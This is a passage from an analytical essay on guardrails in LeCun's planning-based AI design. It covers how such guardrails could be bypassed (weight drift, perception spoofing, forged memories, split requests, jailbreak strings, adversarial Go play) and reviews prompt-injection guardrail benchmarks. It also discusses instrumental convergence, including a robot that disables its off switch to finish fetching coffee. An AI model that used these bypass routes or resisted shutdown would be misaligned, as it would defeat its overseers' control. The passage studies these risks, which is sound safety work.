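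Penalizing actions on which several critics disagree would not help here, because critics that learned from the same fire-free memory would all estimate a cost of zero. A stricter rule would assume the highest risk consistent with the evidence. Ten thousand uses without a fire show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fire rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Under this rule, the critic would assign a cost of 3,000, thirty times the true figure, and the robot would avoid the heater and almost everything else that could conceivably start a fire.

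Human labels could teach the critic about a danger before any accident, since most adults know that laundry can catch fire on a heater without having seen it happen. But as the scaling results show, each further gain in quality takes many times more labels. Gao and colleagues also point out that people sometimes approve of results that only look right, as when a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. When harm is delayed, raters must also predict what will happen long after the part of the plan they can see. They can do this for heaters and stair gates, but they would have no more experience than the critic of the harm a new microbe could cause.

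## Whether separate modules keep the objective under control

LeCun's design keeps the objective in a cost module, separate from the world model and the planner, so designers can find it, read the fixed part and replace it. If the critic, the module's trainable part, underestimates the danger of drying laundry on a heater, engineers at least know which component to retrain. When engineers train a single network on rewards, its objective ends up spread over all its parameters, and changing it means retraining the network.

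Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this advantage in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025). They trained an encoder and a world model, without rewards, on recordings of a dot moving around simulated rooms, and then planned with a cost equal to the distance from a goal. Next they flipped the sign of the cost, so that the dot had to avoid the goal instead of approaching it. The planner did well on this new task without any retraining of the encoder or world model, while policies trained only to reach goals did poorly.

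This flexibility lowered performance on the original task. With good recordings, the planner reached a goal in the next room in about 80 percent of attempts, against 86 to 100 percent for five learned policies, but it handled unfamiliar maze layouts best. The dot's only task was avoidance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a guardrail conflicts with another task, but it is good evidence that a planner can follow a new cost immediately.

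Byrnes criticises most of LeCun's safety claim but accepts that separate modules help. He says that even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion unreadable numbers, it matters that engineers know where each one is stored, what it does and how training updates it. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* went further and suggested that people could check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent acted on it. One commenter there called interpretability extraordinarily hard in this design and even harder in the alternatives. Another thought the benefit depended on training the modules separately, because people could then reason about each module from how it was trained.

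A fixed cost controls the agent only to the extent that other modules don't interfere with it, and in LeCun's design several of them can change it, bypass it or deprive it of the information it needs.

### The configurator's power over the weights

The configurator sets the weight on every term in the cost. In the first cup example, the straight route cost 6 for distance plus 50 for passing the toddler, and the detour cost 10. If the configurator multiplies the guardrail term by 0.05, the penalty falls to 2.5 and the straight route costs 8.5. The robot then walks past the toddler, even though the guardrail itself is unchanged, as LeCun requires.

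Designers could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights, but the planner's choice depends only on the ratio between terms. If the configurator multiplies the distance term by 20 instead, the straight route has a total cost of 170 and the detour 200, so the robot walks past the toddler again. Designers would have to limit the task weights as well, or make the guardrails constraints instead of terms in the sum. LeCun warns against adjusting the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, but both of these examples change only one weight.

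Fixed weights make the agent less adaptable in emergencies such as a kitchen fire, when avoiding floor scratches matters less. A sensible compromise would let the configurator adjust the weights on curiosity and floor scratches but not those on the terms that protect people.

It is also unclear how the configurator would learn to set weights. Suppose engineers trained it to maximize completed errands, and the robot completed 90 in 100 with the guardrail at full strength and 97 with it near zero. Training would push the guardrail's weight towards zero. Making the guardrail immutable was supposed to prevent this kind of drift, but the drift would now happen in the configurator, which does learn.

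In March 2026, LeCun returned to the idea of a learned controller. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a "System M" that switches an agent between learning by watching and learning by acting. They suggest producing it through two nested rounds of optimisation modelled on evolution, with the outer round shaping the controller and the starting state of the learning systems. System M directs learning, whereas the configurator's job includes configuring the cost. If designers built a configurator this way, the outer round would keep whatever settings scored best, so guardrails would survive only if the score penalised violations heavily.

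Leventov's Altruism Controller doesn't avoid this problem, because one of its responses to a suspicious plan is to call the configurator, which would then have to repair a fault it might have caused.

### What the guardrail can see

The configurator primes perception to extract whatever matters for the current task, such as the cup and the counter when the task is to fetch a cup. If priming leaves a toddler out of the state representation, the guardrail can't account for the child, no matter how heavily the guardrail is weighted. Designers could have perception always extract the variables that guardrails need, but this would take some extra computation on every task.

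The encoder can lose the same information without any priming, because LeCun's design trains it to drop details that are hard to predict, and people are hard to predict. LeCun gives the example of driving. Over a few seconds, a driver can predict the car's exact path. Over a whole journey, the prediction leaves out other cars and traffic signals and keeps only the rough route and arrival time. An upper-level guardrail against collisions would then have nothing to score. The lower level would still represent nearby cars, so the system could brake for them, but the upper level might choose a route past a school just as lessons end.

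Freezing the encoder keeps the inputs to a frozen cost from changing their meaning, but it doesn't recover information the encoder discarded. For some hazards, designers could add a detector and a small motion model that feed the guardrail directly. Engineers could check a person detector's distance estimates with a tape measure. This would protect only against hazards that have a detector, so somebody would also have to list the hazards to detect.

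### Learned subgoals

LeCun suggests that a system that plans in levels could use a trained network to measure how far the world is from a subgoal, such as the nut being on the screw. The lower level would then pursue a learned objective, even though the intrinsic cost is fixed.

Suppose the planner's upper level sets a clear doorway as the lower level's goal, and a toddler is sitting in the doorway. The lower level can wait or drag the child out of the way. In LeCun's 2022 diagrams, the lower-level costs measure only whether the doorway is clear, and dragging the child clears it sooner. His later slides put guardrails at every level, which mostly fixes this problem.

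Objectives can also enter the critic from outside. One of the four ways LeCun lists to specify an agent's behaviour is to watch expert teachers, infer what objective they seem to be pursuing, and add it to the critic. A robot that learned from warehouse workers who squeeze past each other could acquire an objective that includes squeezing past people. To prevent this, designers could use learned terms only to rank plans that already satisfy the guardrails. The robot would then be unable to learn from people that a guardrail is too strict. For example, a hospital robot with a rule about keeping its distance could not learn from watching nurses to help a patient out of bed.

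### Habits that outlast the objective

The reactive policy acts without computing the cost. It learns by imitating the planner, so it picks up the planner's actions but not the cost that made them good choices. LeCun also allows engineers to train a policy by having it copy an expert, and then its behaviour may never have been connected to the cost.

Dupoux and colleagues compare methods by when they optimise. A planner optimises when it acts, whereas training turns experience into a reactive policy beforehand. A change to the cost can therefore affect the planner's next decision but affects the policy only after retraining. For example, if a family gets a dog and the manufacturer adds a guardrail about pets, the planner will avoid the dog right away, while a walking policy distilled from a thousand earlier trips may still step on the dog.

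The remedy is to check reactive actions before the robot carries them out, which doesn't require a full safety filter. LeCun's Mode-1 can already run the world model for one step to compare its prediction with what happens next. Designers could score that predicted state with the guardrails before the robot acts, and call the planner if the score is bad. One step is too short to show that a car can no longer stop in time, but the system could also simulate the policy's next ten actions. That takes ten predictions, compared with 90,000 for a search of 300 ten-step plans in each of 30 rounds.

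The check would keep most of the speed, although it would share the world model's errors. A greater difficulty is that several policies can run at once but would have to share the agent's single world model. Designers would have to give the guardrails their own copy of the model or make the policies wait. Even so, the check seems to offer the most benefit of all these repairs relative to its drawbacks.

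### How separate the parts stay in practice

Researchers have studied the relation between planning and habit most closely in MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and searches with it. A learned policy suggests moves to the search, a learned critic scores positions, and the search results train the policy, much as LeCun's planner would train his policy module. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a tight coupling, since search improves the training targets and the training then improves later search.

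In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed parts of MuZero's planning and tested the reduced versions on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and full MuZero got 100.

| How the agent used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead in training, none when tested | 46.7 |
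| Deep search only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Deep search only to produce targets for the policy | 68.5 |
| Both of these, but no search when tested | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and search when tested | 100 |

An agent that had planned throughout training could stop planning during the test and keep about 90 percent of its score. Planning during the test was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. This older result is about games, but it shows why it would be tempting to let a trained robot act on its learned policy alone. The score also does not measure how well the agent respects guardrails, which matter most in rare situations. A policy could fetch cups nearly as well as the planner without having learned the few detours that protected someone.

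Hamrick and colleagues also found that they couldn't freely exchange MuZero's parts. They replaced its search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action evenly instead of using the policy to guide it. Performance collapsed, even when they used the real simulator instead of the learned model. They suggest that the critic was often wrong about actions the policy rarely chose. This is a problem for anyone who adds a guardrail after training, because the guardrail will push the planner towards unusual actions, where the critic's estimates are least reliable.

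MuZero also mixes its objective into its model. Its model learns only by predicting rewards, values and the policy's choices, whereas the model in Sobal's experiment was trained without rewards. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2023, falls in between. It learns to predict its own future representations, but it also trains its encoder and world model on rewards and values, and its policy supplies some of the plans the search starts from. Its parts can also diverge, as Lin found when the policy drifted away from the planner's actions.

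In some newer hybrids, the policy has even more influence. Alrasheed's world model chose among eight proposals from a trained policy, so the cost could only determine which of the eight was used. If all eight brushed against the toddler, a guardrail in that cost would select the one with the gentlest contact.

### Changing the reward after training

The most direct test of whether an agent follows its current objective comes from animal research. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat is planning, it presses less. In some experiments, rats that had pressed the lever hundreds of times kept pressing it, much as the robot's walking policy does not respond to the new dog.

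Researchers have turned this idea into a test for machines called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) traces to such work on rodents and humans. An agent learns to reach two end points, the first with a higher reward than the second. The researchers then change the rewards so that the second is better, but let the agent learn only in the area around the first. Finally, they test it from starting points throughout the environment. An agent that plans with an accurate model should head for the second end point wherever it starts. An agent that relies on stored values will turn away from the first end point if it starts nearby, but will still head for it from farther away.

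MuZero failed to adapt even on simple tasks. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested two more deep-learning methods with learned models, and both adapted poorly. The 2023 work proposed a memory that discards old data only near the change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) made the test harder by adding random variation to the rewards and changing how the environment behaves.

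These agents had to learn the new reward from experience. LeCun's planner would not, because engineers would write the new guardrail into the cost and the planner would apply it everywhere immediately. The change would not reach his critic as directly, because the critic learns from stored costs that the old formula produced. The separate cost module helps a great deal here, because engineers could use the new formula to rescore every state stored alongside those costs, then retrain the critic before releasing the update. They could retrain the policies on new plans at the same time.

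### Goals hidden inside a learned module

A learned module might also develop a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues named such a component a mesa-optimizer in 2019. Suppose a world model became so good at predicting people that it contained a working planner, and that planner began slanting the predictions to steer the robot. The cost module would score every plan correctly based on the predictions it received, but the hidden planner would have slanted those predictions.

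Byrnes thinks this is quite unlikely in systems like LeCun's and that designers could guard against it. In the discussion of *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, one commenter argued that engineers can tailor a world model's structure and training narrowly to prediction. Another reasoned that training produces hidden optimizers because optimization is useful, so a system that already has a planner puts little pressure on its other parts to become optimizers. Someone replied that every module has to optimize something to do its job.

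A commenter on Byrnes's own post objected to the module labels, because he expected the actor and the critic each to contain a partial world model and some ability to plan. He agreed that some versions of the hidden planner are unlikely in practice, but pointed to two other possible failures: the critic may never learn to estimate future cost well, and the actor may learn to pursue something other than what the critic scores. The work of Lin and of Hamrick suggests that milder forms of both already occur. Byrnes's main concern doesn't depend on any of this. He worries that the planner, critic and world model could each do their assigned job and the system could still produce a plan to harm people.

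How well the modules stay separate probably depends on what trains each one. If only prediction errors train the world model, it gets corrected whenever it is too optimistic about a plan the robot carries out. If the cost also trains it, as LeCun's paper allows, the model can lower the cost by predicting favorable outcomes. Designers could keep the cost out of its training, as Sobal's team in effect did by training without rewards, but they would lose a way of focusing the model on what matters for the task.

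A model trained only to predict has no goal, but it can still learn part of the policy that produced its training data. Suppose every recording comes from a robot that slows down near people. The model may learn that a robot near a person moves slowly, whatever speed the planner commands. When the planner then evaluates passing the toddler at full speed, the model predicts a slow, safe pass, and the guardrail adds almost no cost. Engineers can correct this with recordings in which the robot doesn't slow down, preferably made with dummies instead of people.

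### Testing a finished system

Engineers could look for most of these faults without understanding the numbers inside the modules.

| What engineers do | What they measure | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add a guardrail after training, with the reactive policies running | Violations before any retraining | Habits that ignore the new cost |
| Change the cost in one room | Routes the robot plans from other rooms | A critic that keeps old values |
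| Give the configurator thousands of tasks, many of them urgent | The lowest ratio of guardrail weight to task weight | Weights that drift under pressure |
| Put a child-sized doll in the scene during an unrelated task | The change in the guardrail's score | Perception that drops people |
| Make the cost equal for every state | Whether the robot still heads anywhere in particular | Objectives stored outside the cost module |

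The flat cost is the most useful of these for finding hidden goals. Every plan costs the same, so the planner should not favour any destination. If the robot keeps going to the kitchen, engineers could close the usual door. A robot running on habit would probably stop there, while one with a goal stored outside the cost module would look for another way in. Engineers should also start the search from random plans, because under a flat cost a planner that starts from the policy's suggestion will just return it.

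LeCun's agent keeps learning after it goes on sale, so a robot that passed its tests might later fail them. Its makers would have to repeat the tests, or freeze the learned modules between tests, as Leventov suggested doing for the world model.

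## Guardrails at planning time and jailbreaks

Those tests are meant to find faults that develop by accident, but an attacker searches for faults deliberately. An attacker often needs only words to get around a chatbot's safeguards. For example, a jailbreak might hide a dangerous question in a story to get past the model's training.

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that training leaves models open to jailbreaks because it covers only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Most people ask similar questions, so developers can fine-tune a model on good answers to perhaps 80 percent of them, but nobody can cover the rest. He said that adding a seemingly random string of characters, or translating a few words into another language, can be enough to break the model's behaviour.

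The best-known strings of this kind look random but were found by computer search. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings that worked on openly available models, then tried them on commercial ones. With several strings to try for each harmful request, GPT-3.5 complied with 87 percent of the requests, GPT-4 with 47 percent and Claude 2 with 2 percent. Better training evidently makes harmful answers much less likely, but not impossible.

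### The claim and what is right in it

LeCun explained his claim of immunity to jailbreaks most clearly in the July 2025 session that Digital Watch transcribed. He said that a language model gets its objective from the prompt, which specifies it very weakly because the prompt's effect depends entirely on training. The system he proposes "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

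The argument is easy to write down. Let r be a request, T(a, r) the task cost of plan a under that request, and S the set of plans whose predicted states all satisfy the guardrails. The agent chooses

a*(r) = the plan in S with the lowest T(a, r)

For any r, the chosen plan is in S. Suppose a household robot has a hard rule against letting in anyone the family hasn't approved. A stranger at the door says he is a plumber, a pipe has burst and the owner will be furious about the delay. His story can raise the task cost of keeping the door shut without limit, but no plan that lets him in is in S, so the robot compares only other plans, such as phoning the owner.

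A language model in the same position would read its rule and the stranger's story as one text, and its decision would depend on how it was trained to weigh the two. LeCun's planner doesn't weigh them against each other, and it repeats the check every time it plans, so asking again doesn't help. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so someone who asks a forbidden question 300 times may get an answer once.

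The immunity depends on S being a hard constraint. With a soft penalty of 50 for letting in an unapproved visitor, the robot opens the door once it estimates the flood damage at more than 50, and the stranger controls how bad the flood sounds. LeCun's formulas mostly describe soft penalties, which an attacker could outweigh by inventing a big enough emergency.

A hard rule also keeps out a real firefighter, since a true story affects S no more than a false one. Designers could add an exception for emergency crews, but the robot would then have to decide who qualifies, and an impostor could exploit that decision.

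### Where outside input gets in

The robot works out S from its own estimate of the situation, and outsiders supply some of the information behind that estimate.

| Input | What an outsider could do | At the front door |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Change what the cameras see | A disguise makes the robot register the owner's son |
| State estimate and memory | Plant false information that the robot stores | A forged email says the family is expecting a plumber |
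| Task description | Word a request so that the robot sets the wrong goal | "Let the cat in" makes an open door the goal while the stranger waits out of sight |
| Configurator | Make the situation look like one where the rule matters less | The robot treats the visit as a fire and lowers the guardrail's weight |
| Learned classifier in the guardrail | Find inputs that it misjudges | The stranger detector scores the man as someone it knows |

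An agent that keeps learning can also be attacked more gradually. Someone who could stage enough scenes for it might teach its world model that visitors in overalls never steal.

Each of these attacks deceives a component rather than persuading the agent to abandon its rule. The robot fooled by a stranger in disguise applies its rule correctly, but to the wrong person. Designers can guard against this kind of deception by giving the robot a separate way to check the facts, such as a door code or a call to the owner. A chatbot that has accepted a clever argument has no comparable way to check it.

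Deceptions also tend to be narrower than jailbreaks. A disguise that gets a man through the door doesn't affect the rule about knives, while Zou's strings worked across many kinds of forbidden request. But this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because all of LeCun's guardrails depend on the same state representation. An attack that made the encoder fail to detect people would disable every rule about people at once.

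Fooling an image classifier in the physical world is harder than typing a prompt, but researchers have done it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier they tested mislabeled it in every laboratory photograph and in 85 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

A guardrail that never changes gives attackers a fixed target. They can practise on their own copy of the robot for months, and any attack that works on that copy will work on every robot of the same model until the makers replace the module.

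LeCun also wants the leading AI systems to be open source, partly so that more people can examine them for faults. But although an agent cannot change its own guardrail costs, anyone who has the system's files can delete them, and the separate modules make them easy to find. People already remove refusals from open language models by retraining them, so the new design would be no better or worse in this respect.

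### When the guardrail has to judge language

Most jailbreaks target chatbots, and in LeCun's design for a chatbot, the attacker's prompt is an input to the cost function. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described a large network that takes a prompt and a proposed answer and outputs one number, near zero if the answer suits the prompt and large if it doesn't. The system searches for an answer that makes the number small. He said this network is basically the same as the reward models developers already use for fine-tuning, except that they use those models in training and he would use the network to plan.

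This scorer is a learned network that takes a prompt as input, so LeCun's own argument about the long tail applies to it. It will have been trained on a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a prompt unlike any of them might make a harmful answer score well.

His best reply is his proposed training method. The scorer should give a high cost to everything unlike its training examples, and he prefers methods that limit how many combinations of prompt and answer can have a low cost. If this worked, every answer to a strange prompt would have a high cost and the system could decline, whereas a language model would keep writing. That would be a real improvement, but the system would also decline many unusual questions from honest people, who ask most of them. Nobody has shown that such training works for open-ended conversation.

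Designers could instead hide the prompt from the guardrail and have it score only the answer, so that an attacker could not use the prompt to sway it. But whether an answer is harmful often depends on context. A nurse on a poison helpline needs to know what dose of a painkiller is lethal, and a guardrail that sees only the answer has to allow it for everyone or for no one. If the guardrail also considers who is asking, an attacker can pretend to be a nurse.

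### Requests in harmless steps

An attacker can also split a forbidden request into parts that are each allowed. Suppose a hospital's assistant has a guardrail against revealing which patient a record belongs to. One caller asks for the patient's postcode, another for the date of birth and another for the sex, and no single answer identifies anyone. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that these three facts together uniquely identified 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle later estimated 63 percent.

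The guardrail fails here because it scores only the states that one plan leads to, and as far as the agent can predict, none of the three plans leads to a bad state. Designers could have it score everything the agent has disclosed so far, since the architecture has a memory for past states and costs. That would stop a careless caller, but not one who got two of the facts from the hospital and the third from a shop, because neither the agent nor a human receptionist would know enough to detect the caller's plan.

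### Experiments with predictive guardrails

The closest experiments use agents built on language models, with another language model predicting what each action would lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a guardrail of this kind for agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of the Python programming language to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but it can break other services that rely on the old version.

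SafePred gives its predictor the current screen, the proposed action, the task, a list of safety policies and the last seven steps. The predictor describes in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then lists the policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent doesn't carry out the action. It receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

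Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent. One benchmark, WASP, plants hostile instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages that the agent reads while working. The agent complied with the safety policies in 54.8 percent of tasks without protection, 89.3 percent when its instructions included the policies, 92.9 percent with HarmonyGuard (a guardrail that considers only the current state), and 97.6 percent with SafePred. SafePred also raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 63.1 to 97.6 percent, because the agent no longer followed the planted instructions.

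On the other benchmark, OS-Harm, compliance rose from 87 to 99 percent. Prediction contributed less to this gain than one would expect from the totals. On the tasks with delayed risks, where prediction should matter most, the unprotected agent already complied 93.2 percent of the time. When guardrails labeled individual recorded steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. Most of the benefit probably came from checking each action against explicit policies and telling the agent how to improve.

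These are good results against planted instructions, one way outsiders can reach LeCun's agent. They provide little evidence about jailbreaks, because Chen and colleagues assume that the agent and its user mean no harm. WASP also predates SafePred, so nobody wrote its attacks to fool SafePred's predictor, which reads the same hostile page as the agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a guardrail is only as good as its reasoning and policies.

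Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much the prediction itself contributes. They ran four newer agents with no forecasts, with optional forecasts that the agent could request and ignore, and with enforced forecasts that blocked any action the predictor judged too risky. The agents worked on digital workflows with limits on tools, files and information, and on simulated household jobs.

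| Agent | Workflow safety, no forecast | Optional | Enforced | Household jobs done safely, no forecast | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Optional forecasts made two of the four agents less safe in the workflows. The agents requested a forecast in only 25 to 47 percent of workflows, and although they usually changed their action afterwards, the new action was seldom safer. Enforced checks improved all four agents' safety scores in the workflows, which supports LeCun's view that a guardrail should constrain an agent instead of advising it. In the household, however, enforcement clearly helped only one agent, perhaps because the limits in a workflow are explicit while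 a household hazard takes more foresight to recognise. Enforcement also used about six times as many tokens in the workflows and three times as many in the household.

The team then corrupted the forecasts given to the Qwen agent. Replacing the real explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts brought safety to 90.1 and completion down to 13.7 out of 100. When a broken guardrail keeps stopping an agent, the agent rarely gets far enough to violate anything, so a safety score means little without the completion score. Anyone testing LeCun's immunity claim would also have to count the honest requests that the planner refuses.

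Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and used the actual result in place of the forecast. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Knowing exactly what each step would do did not prevent violations over the whole task, a weakness that split requests exploit.

Some of the failures they found would not occur in LeCun's planner. Their agents sometimes took a forecast of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without verifying anything. A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost can't misread or ignore a forecast, but it also has no other way to judge a plan when the forecast is wrong.

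### Attacks on planners

Go programs provide the clearest evidence of what a determined attacker can do to a system that plans. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, searches many moves ahead. Its world model is perfect because the exact rules are built in, and it learns only to judge positions and pick out promising moves.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering play into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, although it was weak enough overall that amateurs could beat it. Searching further made KataGo harder to beat, but the opponent still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo remained vulnerable even after its developers retrained it against the attack.

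KataGo's objective was fixed and could not be changed by persuasion, which is the property LeCun wants for guardrails. Wang's team still made it lose. The team had advantages that a stranger at the door lacks, since an opponent in Go makes every other move and the team could practise against its own copy of KataGo for as long as it liked.

Small changes to the state can also mislead a planner. Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues reported the same year that adding two meaningless stones to the board made KataGo play a losing move in 58 percent of the games they tested when it used a light search.

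There is less evidence for learned world models of the kind LeCun builds. Agrawal and colleagues' gains from adversarial training suggest that their original model was fragile, but they did not test it against an attacker who chooses what the camera sees, and their planner had no guardrail to defeat.

### What the design would stop

If a rule depends only on physical facts, acts as a hard constraint and covers every action, including those of the reactive policy, then arguments, role-play, flattery and repeated asking should fail to get around it. A robot that must keep its arm away from people would be very hard to talk into hitting someone. This is a substantial advantage over a robot controlled by a language model, though designers could get much of the same protection today by putting a safety filter between the language model and the motors.

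The attacker would then have to fool the sensors, forge the information the agent relies on, split the request or alter the software. These are mostly harder and more expensive than typing a prompt, and some leave evidence behind. For guardrails that must judge language, such as a rule against giving dangerous advice, the attacker would face a trained scorer instead of the model's trained refusals, and trying many wordings might work against both. The design would therefore help chatbots, which people jailbreak most, much less than it would help robots.

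LeCun told the Digital Watch audience that designing or training the guardrails is "not a solved problem". Nobody yet knows how often attacks on them would succeed, because no general-purpose agent of this kind is in use. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his argument that there are no domestic robots because machines still can't do what a ten-year-old can. A fair test would give the same attackers equal time, and full knowledge of both designs, to break a planner and a language-model agent that follow identical rules.

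## Whether AI would seek dominance without a drive for it

Even without an attacker, an agent might resist the people meant to control it. LeCun thinks an AI would do this only if somebody built in a drive to dominate. He and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American.

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence does not determine the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which hardwired survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals win status, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the pursuit of status go together. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which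 help an animal fight but do not make it want to. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so in their view an AI will have no survival instinct unless its builders install one.

Zador and LeCun compare species to argue that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun add that among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

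These examples are decent evidence that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate. They are weaker evidence that a very capable AI would be safe, because one species can control another's fate without wishing to. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil, though hardly any of them wanted power over orangutans. The remark about clever people has a similar weakness, because it compares people with one another, and people differ far less from each other in intelligence than they do from orangutans.

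### The coffee robot

The main argument against Zador and LeCun does not assume any drive to dominate. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal, because each would help it succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea and called it instrumental convergence. Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence can serve any goal. They disagree only about what an intelligent agent would do to achieve its goal.

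Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known example, a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. He made the example precise in an online exchange about the article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will interfere.

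In Russell's example any chance is enough because pressing the button is free. In a version with costs, failing the task costs 100, there is a 10 percent chance that the owner will switch the robot off before it finishes, and disabling the switch costs 1 in time and effort. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects an average cost of 10. If it disables the switch, it pays 1. The planner therefore disables the switch unless a guardrail charges more than 9 for doing so. In general, the charge has to exceed

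p × L − k

where p is the chance that somebody switches the robot off, L is the cost of failing, and k is the cost of preventing the switch-off.

| Situation | Cost of failing | Chance of switch-off | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errand | 100 | 10% | More than 9 |
| Owner seldom interferes | 100 | 1% | Anything above 0 |
| Owner is worried about the robot | 100 | 50% | More than 49 |
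| Important job | 10,000 | 10% | More than 999 |

The third row is the most troubling because an owner is most likely to reach for the switch when the robot is doing something wrong. A guardrail strong enough for ordinary errands could fail when the owner needs it.

LeCun replied in the exchange that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off. This answer works for errands but not for jobs that never end, such as keeping a house clean. If each day without cleaning has a cost of 1 and the critic discounts later costs by a factor of 0.999 a day, a permanent switch-off has a total cost of 1,000. A 10 percent chance of one has an expected cost of 100, so a guardrail cost would have to exceed 99 to protect the switch.

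LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, citing the orangutan's lack of domination behaviour as evidence. This may be true of animals, which probably don't work out many indirect ways to get what they want. But in LeCun's planner, a subgoal has no separate strength. A cost reduction of 9 counts the same whether it comes from satisfying a built-in drive or from disabling a switch. A planner that looks only ten seconds ahead would miss most of the reductions available through subgoals, but one that plans further ahead would find more.

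### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's agent would also have needs of its own, and Byrnes argues that three of them give it reasons to seek control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and expects that people may not always recharge it, could charm them into doing so or, better still, arrange to recharge without anyone's permission. A robot that dislikes pain has a reason to control anyone who might cause pain or fail to prevent it. A curious robot has a reason to escape people who give it nothing new to do.

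Byrnes thinks removing these drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and an agent that only wanted to design a better solar cell would still do better with more money, more laboratories and nobody able to stop it.

How strongly the drives would make the robot resist being switched off depends on the cost assigned to being off, which LeCun's formulas don't specify. If the intrinsic cost adds up only while the robot is running, being off adds nothing to the total. A robot whose hunger and pain add 2 an hour would then be better off switched off, and could lower its total by provoking its owner into doing it. If praise also subtracts 3 an hour, the total falls by 1 for every hour the robot runs, so it has a reason to stay on. Where the designers put zero on the cost scale therefore determines whether the robot has a reason to keep running,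 though it hardly matters when the robot compares two routes to the kitchen.

Byrnes's argument also depends on the agent being capable. A robot vacuum cleaner's drive to recharge is harmless, but the same drive would matter much more in a system that could hire people, move money or copy itself to other computers.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of instrumental convergence. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One path shuts it off permanently, and the other leads to a corridor with three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. If each of these four final states has a random reward, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best plan avoids the off state three times out of four. With 99 rooms, it avoids the off state 99 times out of 100.

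The general result covers environments in which one choice leaves open everything another choice does and more, in a precise sense that involves symmetry between the options. In these environments, for most reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the distant future does best by keeping the larger set of options open. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, so such an agent also keeps power. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, which is a direct reply to Zador and LeCun.

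However, "most reward functions" refers to a share of all possible functions, and designers do not choose a cost function at random. In the example with three rooms, a quarter of the random rewards make the off state the best one, and designers who wanted an obedient robot would try to pick one of those. The theorem does not estimate how often they would succeed. It shows that designers have to aim for an obedient robot, which LeCun accepts.

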